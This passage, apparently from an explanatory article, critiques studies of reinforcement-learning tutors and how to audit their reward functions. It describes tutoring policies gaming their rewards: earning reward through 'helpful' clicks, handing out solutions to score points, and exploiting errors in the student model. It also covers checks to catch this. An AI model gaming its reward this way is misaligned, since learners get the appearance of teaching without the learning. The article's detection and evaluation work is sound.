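The limits themselves worked less well. No run on Junyi met all of them, and on average the demand cost did not change while the cost for too little progress went up. Olukola and Rahimi say these limits were especially tight because they set each one at 90% of the unconstrained agent's cost. But they also allowed a 10% tolerance, so a run passed if each cost was just 1% below the unconstrained agent's. Limits defined relative to a bad tutor are also a poor guide to what is acceptable, and the researchers suggest that real systems should base them on educational goals.

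The 54% improvement on XES3G5M also needs checking, because the unconstrained agent's engagement and costs match those from an earlier simulation to every reported digit. The earlier simulation had 15 invented concepts and the XES3G5M one has 14, so the researchers may have copied the wrong row or reused the old baseline.

Olukola and Rahimi offer only weak evidence for their claim that subtracting weighted penalties from the reward can't replace limits. They base it on the fact that their agent with penalties did exactly as well as the one without, but their figures for the 15-concept simulation suggest that something went wrong in training. The penalty was half the progress cost plus the whole cost of engagement without mastery. Subtracting it leaves the unconstrained policy with 34.64 − 0.46 − 27.14 = 7.04, and MC-CPO's policy with 32.73 − 0.44 − 23.14 = 9.15. An agent maximising the penalised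 reward should therefore have moved towards MC-CPO's policy.

### Is a correct answer without an upgrade reward hacking?

Olukola and Rahimi also looked for reward hacking in the platforms' records of real students. They counted every correct answer that didn't come with a rise in the student's recorded mastery. These answers made up 26.5% of the interactions they analysed on Junyi (90,485 of 340,988) and 3.1% on XES3G5M. They take both figures as confirmation that the reward hacking in their simulations happens on real platforms.

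When a correct answer brings no upgrade, the usual reason is that the student has already mastered the skill or that the platform, like many others, waits for several correct answers before recording mastery. ASSISTments normally requires three in a row, according to IEEE DataPort's *Assistment2009*. A student who gets the first three questions right meets that criterion as fast as possible, but two of the three correct answers come without an upgrade, so 67% of that student's interactions would count as reward hacking by this measure. Olukola and Rahimi don't explain how Junyi decides on upgrades, so readers can't tell how much of the 26.5% arises in this way.

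They attribute the difference between the platforms to the students, who answered 65% of questions correctly on Junyi and 83% on XES3G5M. How they measured mastery probably matters more. They used the platform's own upgrades on Junyi, but on XES3G5M they estimated mastery from correct answers, so a correct answer would normally raise the estimate.

Reward hacking also requires a policy that optimizes a proxy, and the paper doesn't show that either platform had trained one on engagement. Some of these correct answers may well have wasted the student's time, but a teacher with no reward function can also set too many easy questions. Better evidence of reward hacking would be a rise in such answers after a platform started training its tutor on engagement, with no improvement in what students could do on their own.

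## Check the reward before and after students meet it

A hospital that waited for that kind of evidence would discover a bad reward only after its tutor had taught several groups of trainees. Some easier checks need no students. Only a trial can establish that a reward leads to learning, but these checks can save the hospital from running one that was bound to fail.

### Look for the cheapest way to score

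Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, trained a chatbot that helps children of about 9 to 12 work out the volume of a box. When a child writes to it, the chatbot sends a direct hint, a guiding prompt, some encouragement or a smiley. Its reward for each child is

R = (test questions wrong before and right after) − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quits.

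Ten clicks on the "helpful" button therefore add as much to the reward as one more correct test answer, while it takes 77 hints to cancel one correct answer. If a child clicked "helpful" after each of 20 hints and learned nothing, the chatbot's reward would be 2 − 0.26 = 1.74. The average child in the first of the paper's two studies improved by only 0.84 questions, so a reward of 1.74 would look like very good teaching. The penalty for quitting is better designed because it cancels the largest possible improvement on the eight-question test, so the chatbot can't gain by driving weak learners away.

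This doesn't mean the chatbot optimized for clicks, and having to choose replies from a prewritten list limited what it could do. But the designer now knows to check whether clicks and test scores rise together.

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) describes a reading app for German primary schools that used a simpler reward. After a mistake, a cartoon owl gives the child feedback, a hint or the solution. The policy earns up to one point if the child's next answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The easiest way to earn that point is to show the solution, at least when the child is retrying the same word. Children who struggled got more solutions, while children who were doing well got more chances to try again. That may have been sensible teaching, but this reward could produce the same pattern even if the solutions taught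 nothing.

A designer with a simulator can also score a few deliberately bad tutors, such as one that always gives the answer, one that sets only the easiest cases and one that ends the lesson as soon as it can. If any of them comes close to a competent tutor's score, the reward needs more work.

### Read what the trained policy does

Training may produce an exploit that nobody anticipated, so the designer should check the trained policy's actions before students use it. A simple count of actions showed that SmartTutor's mixed reward led to encouragement in a third of interactions. Transcripts are also worth reading, starting with those that earned the most reward, because they are the most likely to contain an exploit.

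It also helps to know what the policy's choices depend on. Ruan and colleagues used integrated gradients, which divides a neural network's output among its inputs. The table gives the inputs' average contributions to the probability of each reply.

| Reply | Pre-test score | Maths anxiety | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hint | +7.5% | +8.8% | −0.4% |
| Smiley | −7.5% | −7.4% | +0.6% |
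| Encouragement | +4.1% | −8.2% | +0.4% |
| Guiding prompt | −4.2% | +6.8% | −0.7% |

The policy chose its replies based on two facts that were fixed before the lesson began. It hardly used anything else, including the number of failed attempts, the current step of the problem and whether the child had just asked for help. It therefore adapted to the child but barely to how the lesson was going.

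Children with higher pre-test scores were more likely to get direct hints. Ruan and colleagues suggest that these children may need less of the productive struggle that new mathematics requires. That is plausible, but it would have been just as easy to explain why weaker children got the direct hints. A better check is to retrain the policy and see whether the pattern returns. This matters here because the researchers built the policy from an earlier one that was still changing after 28 updates.

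### Try it on several kinds of simulated student

A policy trained on one student model should do well on that model, so a high score there is weak evidence that it will help real students. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes a stricter test. The designer fits several plausible student models to earlier data and runs every policy on every model. A new policy is worth a trial if it beats the current one on every model.

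Suppose the hospital's tutor has time for six lessons, and the goal is for trainees to diagnose as many diseases as possible a month later. One policy teaches six diseases once each, and the other teaches three diseases twice each. The designer has three models of how trainees learn:

- **No forgetting:** a trainee can diagnose a disease with probability 60% after one lesson and 84% after two.
- **Forgetting:** the probabilities a month later are 20% and 60%.
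- **Slow learning, no forgetting:** the probabilities are 30% and 51%.

| Expected diseases diagnosed after a month | No forgetting | Forgetting | Slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six diseases, one lesson each | 3.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Three diseases, two lessons each | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.53 |

Neither policy scores higher in every column. Averaging the columns would favour six diseases (2.20 against 1.95), but only because two of the three models leave out forgetting. It would be better to test some trainees a month after a lesson to see which column describes them. Hallmark's simulation had only one column, so it could not have shown that cutting reviews was risky.

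Averaging results across student models can hide opposite effects. *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, a student project by Argento and Wu, compared tutors trained on a judge's preferences with tutors trained on quiz results. The preference-trained tutors spread their teaching over more concepts on two versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing, but over fewer on deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network. All three differences were statistically significant, but the effect was not when Argento and Wu pooled the models (p = 0.054).

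Designers can also vary a single student model. Zainal Azhar and colleagues made their simulated learners stronger or weaker than those in the data, and their policy did worse, especially with the weaker learners. A more detailed description of the student's state made the policy more robust.

The matrix can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. Its developers used it to choose a policy for a tutor that teaches fractions. The policy assigned the quickest problems first and skipped those the student seemed to have mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by between 0.31 and 2.23 points, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. In an experiment with 220 fourth and fifth graders, students averaged 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the old one.

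Every student model used problem times from old records. In those records, students had usually reached the quick problems late, after a lot of practice. When the new policy set these problems first, students took much longer on them. Adding more student models would not have helped unless one of them had treated time differently. The new students also differed from those in the earlier data.

### Estimate its value from old records

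Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old tutor to estimate how a new policy would do. One method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight. If the record contains several decisions, the weight is the product, over those decisions, of

(probability that the new policy makes this decision) / (probability that the old policy made it).

The estimate is the average of weight × result. It doesn't depend on a student model, but the old tutor must have recorded its probabilities and must sometimes have made the choices the new one is likely to make.

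Suppose the hospital's old tutor responded to mistakes at random, giving a hint with 80% probability and an explanation with 20% probability. Of 100 trainees, 80 got a hint and 20 got an explanation. The new policy would give an explanation 90% of the time.

| | Trainees | Weight | Right on second attempt | Unaided test a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 80 | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 | 50% | 60% |
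| Explanation | 20 | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 70% | 55% |
| Old tutor's average | | | 54% | 59% |
| Estimate for the new policy | | | 68% | 55.5% |

The new policy looks much better if the reward is correct second attempts. But the same weights can be used to estimate any result in the records, and the estimate for the unaided test suggests that scores would fall. A designer who estimates only the reward would miss this, however accurate the estimate is.

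The estimate is also noisier than one from 100 equally weighted trainees, because most of the weight falls on 20 of them. The effective sample size, the usual measure of this, is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), or about 25 here. The fall in test scores could therefore easily be due to chance, but it is a good reason to collect more data before releasing the policy.

The problem gets much worse with longer lessons. Suppose the old tutor chose at random between two actions at each decision, while the new policy has a fixed choice for each. About half the old records will match the new policy if a lesson has one decision, but only about one in 1,024 will if it has ten. A tutor that makes as many decisions as Deep Thought would need far more records than its developers had.

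Importance sampling therefore suits short sequences, such as the choice of up to six concepts in Refraction, the fractions game. Mandel and colleagues used it to pick the policies they then tested on real players.

A surprisingly good estimate is a reason to suspect an error. In a student project at Stanford, Bora trained a tutoring policy that changed only about 11% of the choices in the existing data, yet its estimated value was 60% higher. If every choice contributed equally, the changed choices would have to be worth more than six times the average. Bora concluded that the estimate was wrong, partly because it rose further as the policy became more deterministic.

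Ruan and colleagues used importance sampling to compare 108 set-ups for training their second policy. The highest of 108 noisy estimates will probably be too high, so a designer should re-estimate the winner's value on records that weren't used to choose it.

The evaluation can also use information that the live tutor won't have. Girard and colleagues estimated each student's ability from the student's complete record, including answers that came after the decision being evaluated. They acknowledge that a tutor can't do this with a new student, so its first choices would be worse than in the evaluation. They also recommend reporting the student model's calibration alongside the results.

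### Compare it with a strong alternative

After these checks, the hospital needs a trial that randomly assigns each trainee to a tutor. The choice of comparison tutor matters a great deal.

In controlled experiments up to 2018 on using reinforcement learning to choose students' next activity, the overall record looks good:

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Trained policy beat every alternative | 21 |
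| Trained policy helped only weaker students | 4 |
| Trained policy beat some alternatives but not others | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| An alternative beat the trained policy | 1 |

But many of the alternatives were weak. Riedmann and colleagues point out that 71% of the experiments that found a benefit compared the trained policy only with random choice or with other trained policies that had no record of working well. Among the experiments that found no benefit, the figure was 35%.

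The results were also much weaker in schools, perhaps partly because students in a classroom also learn the material elsewhere, which makes the effect of one tutor harder to detect. Only three of 15 classroom experiments found a significant overall advantage, and four more found one for some students. Flashcard-style tasks, where psychologists already had good models of memory, showed a clear benefit most often, in 11 of 14 experiments.

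Many newer systems have never been tested this way. Riedmann and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 37 of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education used only logged or simulated data.

Their own trial compared the trained owl with a strong baseline, a version that followed a fixed sequence written by educational psychologists. They randomly assigned 56 children to one of the two. Over five weeks, the average reading percentile rose from 38 to 53 with the trained owl and from 34 to 51 with the experts' version, with no significant difference between them. If the comparison group had used no app, the trained owl might well have looked like a success, because an earlier trial had already found that the experts' version improved word recognition.

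The paper reports that the policy's reward rose steadily and ended 41.5% higher than in training on old data. This figure is a running total of rewards that are never negative, so for any one child it can never fall. It also depends on how many mistakes a child makes, because the policy acts only after mistakes. The average reward per decision for both versions of the owl would have been more informative.

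A baseline's name can be misleading. Islam called the non-adaptive baseline in the classroom trial "Expert", but experts had designed only the kinds of activity, so beating this baseline is less impressive than beating an expert's choices.

The trial also needs about 16/d² students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That is 64 per group for a difference of 0.5 and about 710 for a difference of 0.15. A pre-test that correlates at 0.7 with the final test roughly halves these numbers. Even with such a pre-test, a hospital with 60 trainees a year could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 or more. To detect a smaller one, it would need to run the trial with other hospitals.

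### Test without the tutor, and later

A trial in Taipei shows how to do this on a large scale. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot. For half the students, a policy chose the difficulty of each practice problem. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard, which is common practice. In June 2025, everyone took a written exam in person with no digital devices, and outside graders marked it.

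Students with the trained policy scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (p < 0.05). The exam came after five months, so it presumably also tested what students remembered from early modules. The paper equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling by assuming that students improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, but it notes that such rates differ between subjects.

A language model counted students' serious attempts and rated how productively they used the chatbot, but the policy got no direct reward for either. It used both measures to estimate what the student knew, and chose the problems that its student model predicted would lead to the best performance. This reduces the policy's incentive to encourage activity for its own sake, though a policy could still exploit errors in the student model.

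The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers excluded students who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or had a programme that wasn't comparable. The share who left didn't differ significantly between the groups. If the policy had no effect on the excluded students, its average effect over everyone would be about 0.11.

Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement, because students with the trained policy spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, and these differences statistically account for almost the whole effect. This doesn't justify rewarding the next tutor for time, because the researchers didn't assign students to spend more time, and the policy also set harder problems, which take longer. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, but their evidence is a pilot with 28 students. In the pilot, a one-level rise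 in difficulty raised exam scores by an estimated 0.417 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.358, so the effect of difficulty could still be large.

### Check who gained

The average can rise while some students do worse, and a policy may do best with students who are easy to teach. Results by subgroup can reveal this, but it is easy to read too much into them.

Ruan and colleagues found no significant overall difference between their chatbot and a version with no chatbot or story, in either of two studies. Children who scored 0 to 2 out of 8 on the pre-test seemed to do better, improving by about two questions with the chatbot in both studies. But children who start with very low scores tend to improve anyway through regression to the mean, so only a comparison with the control group can show whether the chatbot helped. In the second study, that comparison was significant before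 correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.013), with seven children in one group and five in the other. The researchers made six such comparisons, one for each of three pre-test groups in each study. Multiplying the p-value by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.078, and they acknowledge that the result isn't significant after correction.

The comparison also can't show that the trained policy was responsible, because the control group had no hints at all. A chatbot choosing among the same four replies at random would have been a better control.

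In Taipei, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.012), while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 (p = 0.941). The policy may well help beginners more, but the trial doesn't establish this, because the difference between the two groups, 0.207, is only about 1.5 times its standard error (calculated from the reported effects and p-values). Detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

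The hospital should therefore choose two or three subgroups before the trial, such as trainees with low pre-test scores, and test the difference between them directly. Even an uncertain sign that the weakest trainees are doing worse is a reason to look at their transcripts.

### What a trial of a product can reveal about a reward

Most trials of AI tutors compare one product with another, or with no tutor. To test a reward function properly, you need two tutors that differ only in their reward. But if a product trial recorded both practice and an unaided test, a designer can still check which group would have scored higher under each candidate reward.

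Bastani and colleagues' trial is a good one to use. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, students practised with standard ChatGPT, a version that gave hints, or only their books and notes. The Taipei trial provides three more comparisons.

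| Comparison | Candidate reward | Difference in reward | Difference on unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint version against standard ChatGPT | Correct practice answers | About +53% | About +20% |
| Trained policy against fixed order (Taipei) | Problems completed | About the same | +0.15 standard deviations |
| Trained policy against fixed order (Taipei) | Time on the platform | Higher | +0.15 standard deviations |
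| Trained policy against fixed order (Taipei) | Chat quality, as rated by a language model | Higher | +0.15 standard deviations |

A reward based on correct practice answers would have ranked the two versions of ChatGPT in the right order, but it would have wrongly ranked standard ChatGPT above practising alone. A reward based on the number of problems completed would have missed the benefit in Taipei entirely, because most students did only the required number.

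Ranking the groups by either time or chat quality would have identified the better one. A measure that fails this check is probably a bad reward, but passing is weaker evidence that it is a good one, because none of these tutors had been trained to maximise time or chat quality. A tutor trained to do so may find ways to raise them that nobody in the trial used, so a reward that passes still needs its own trial.

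### A one-page audit sheet

The hospital could fill in one copy for each new version of the reward. The numbers are examples.

| When | Check | Write down | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Goal | What trainees should be able to do, for which patients, after how long and with what help | The goal is just the reward in other words |
| Before training | Exchange rates | How much of each other term equals one more correct unaided diagnosis | A senior doctor would refuse the trade |
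| Before training | Cheapest score | The reward for tutors that give answers, set easy cases or end early | Any of them comes close to a competent tutor |
| Before training | Past trials | Which group the reward would have favoured, and which did better on the test | The two disagree without a good explanation |
| Before release | Actions | Counts of each action, plus 20 random transcripts and the 20 with the highest reward | The highest-reward transcripts show poor teaching |
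| Before release | Student models | Results under at least three models, including one that forgets | It loses to the current tutor under a model that may be right |
| Before release | Old records | Estimated reward, estimated test score and effective sample size | The reward rises but the test score falls |
| Trial | Comparison | The best existing tutor, random assignment and the number of trainees needed | The trial is too small to detect a worthwhile gain |
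| Trial | Test | Unaided diagnosis of new patients after four weeks, counting everyone who started | The new tutor does no better than the cheaper one |
| Trial | Subgroups | Two or three groups chosen in advance, and the difference between them | The weakest trainees do worse than with the old tutor |
| In use | Drift | Reward and delayed test scores for a random sample under each new version | The reward keeps rising and the test scores don't |
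| In use | Responsibility | Who reads these results, how often, and who can switch the tutor off | Nobody has the job |
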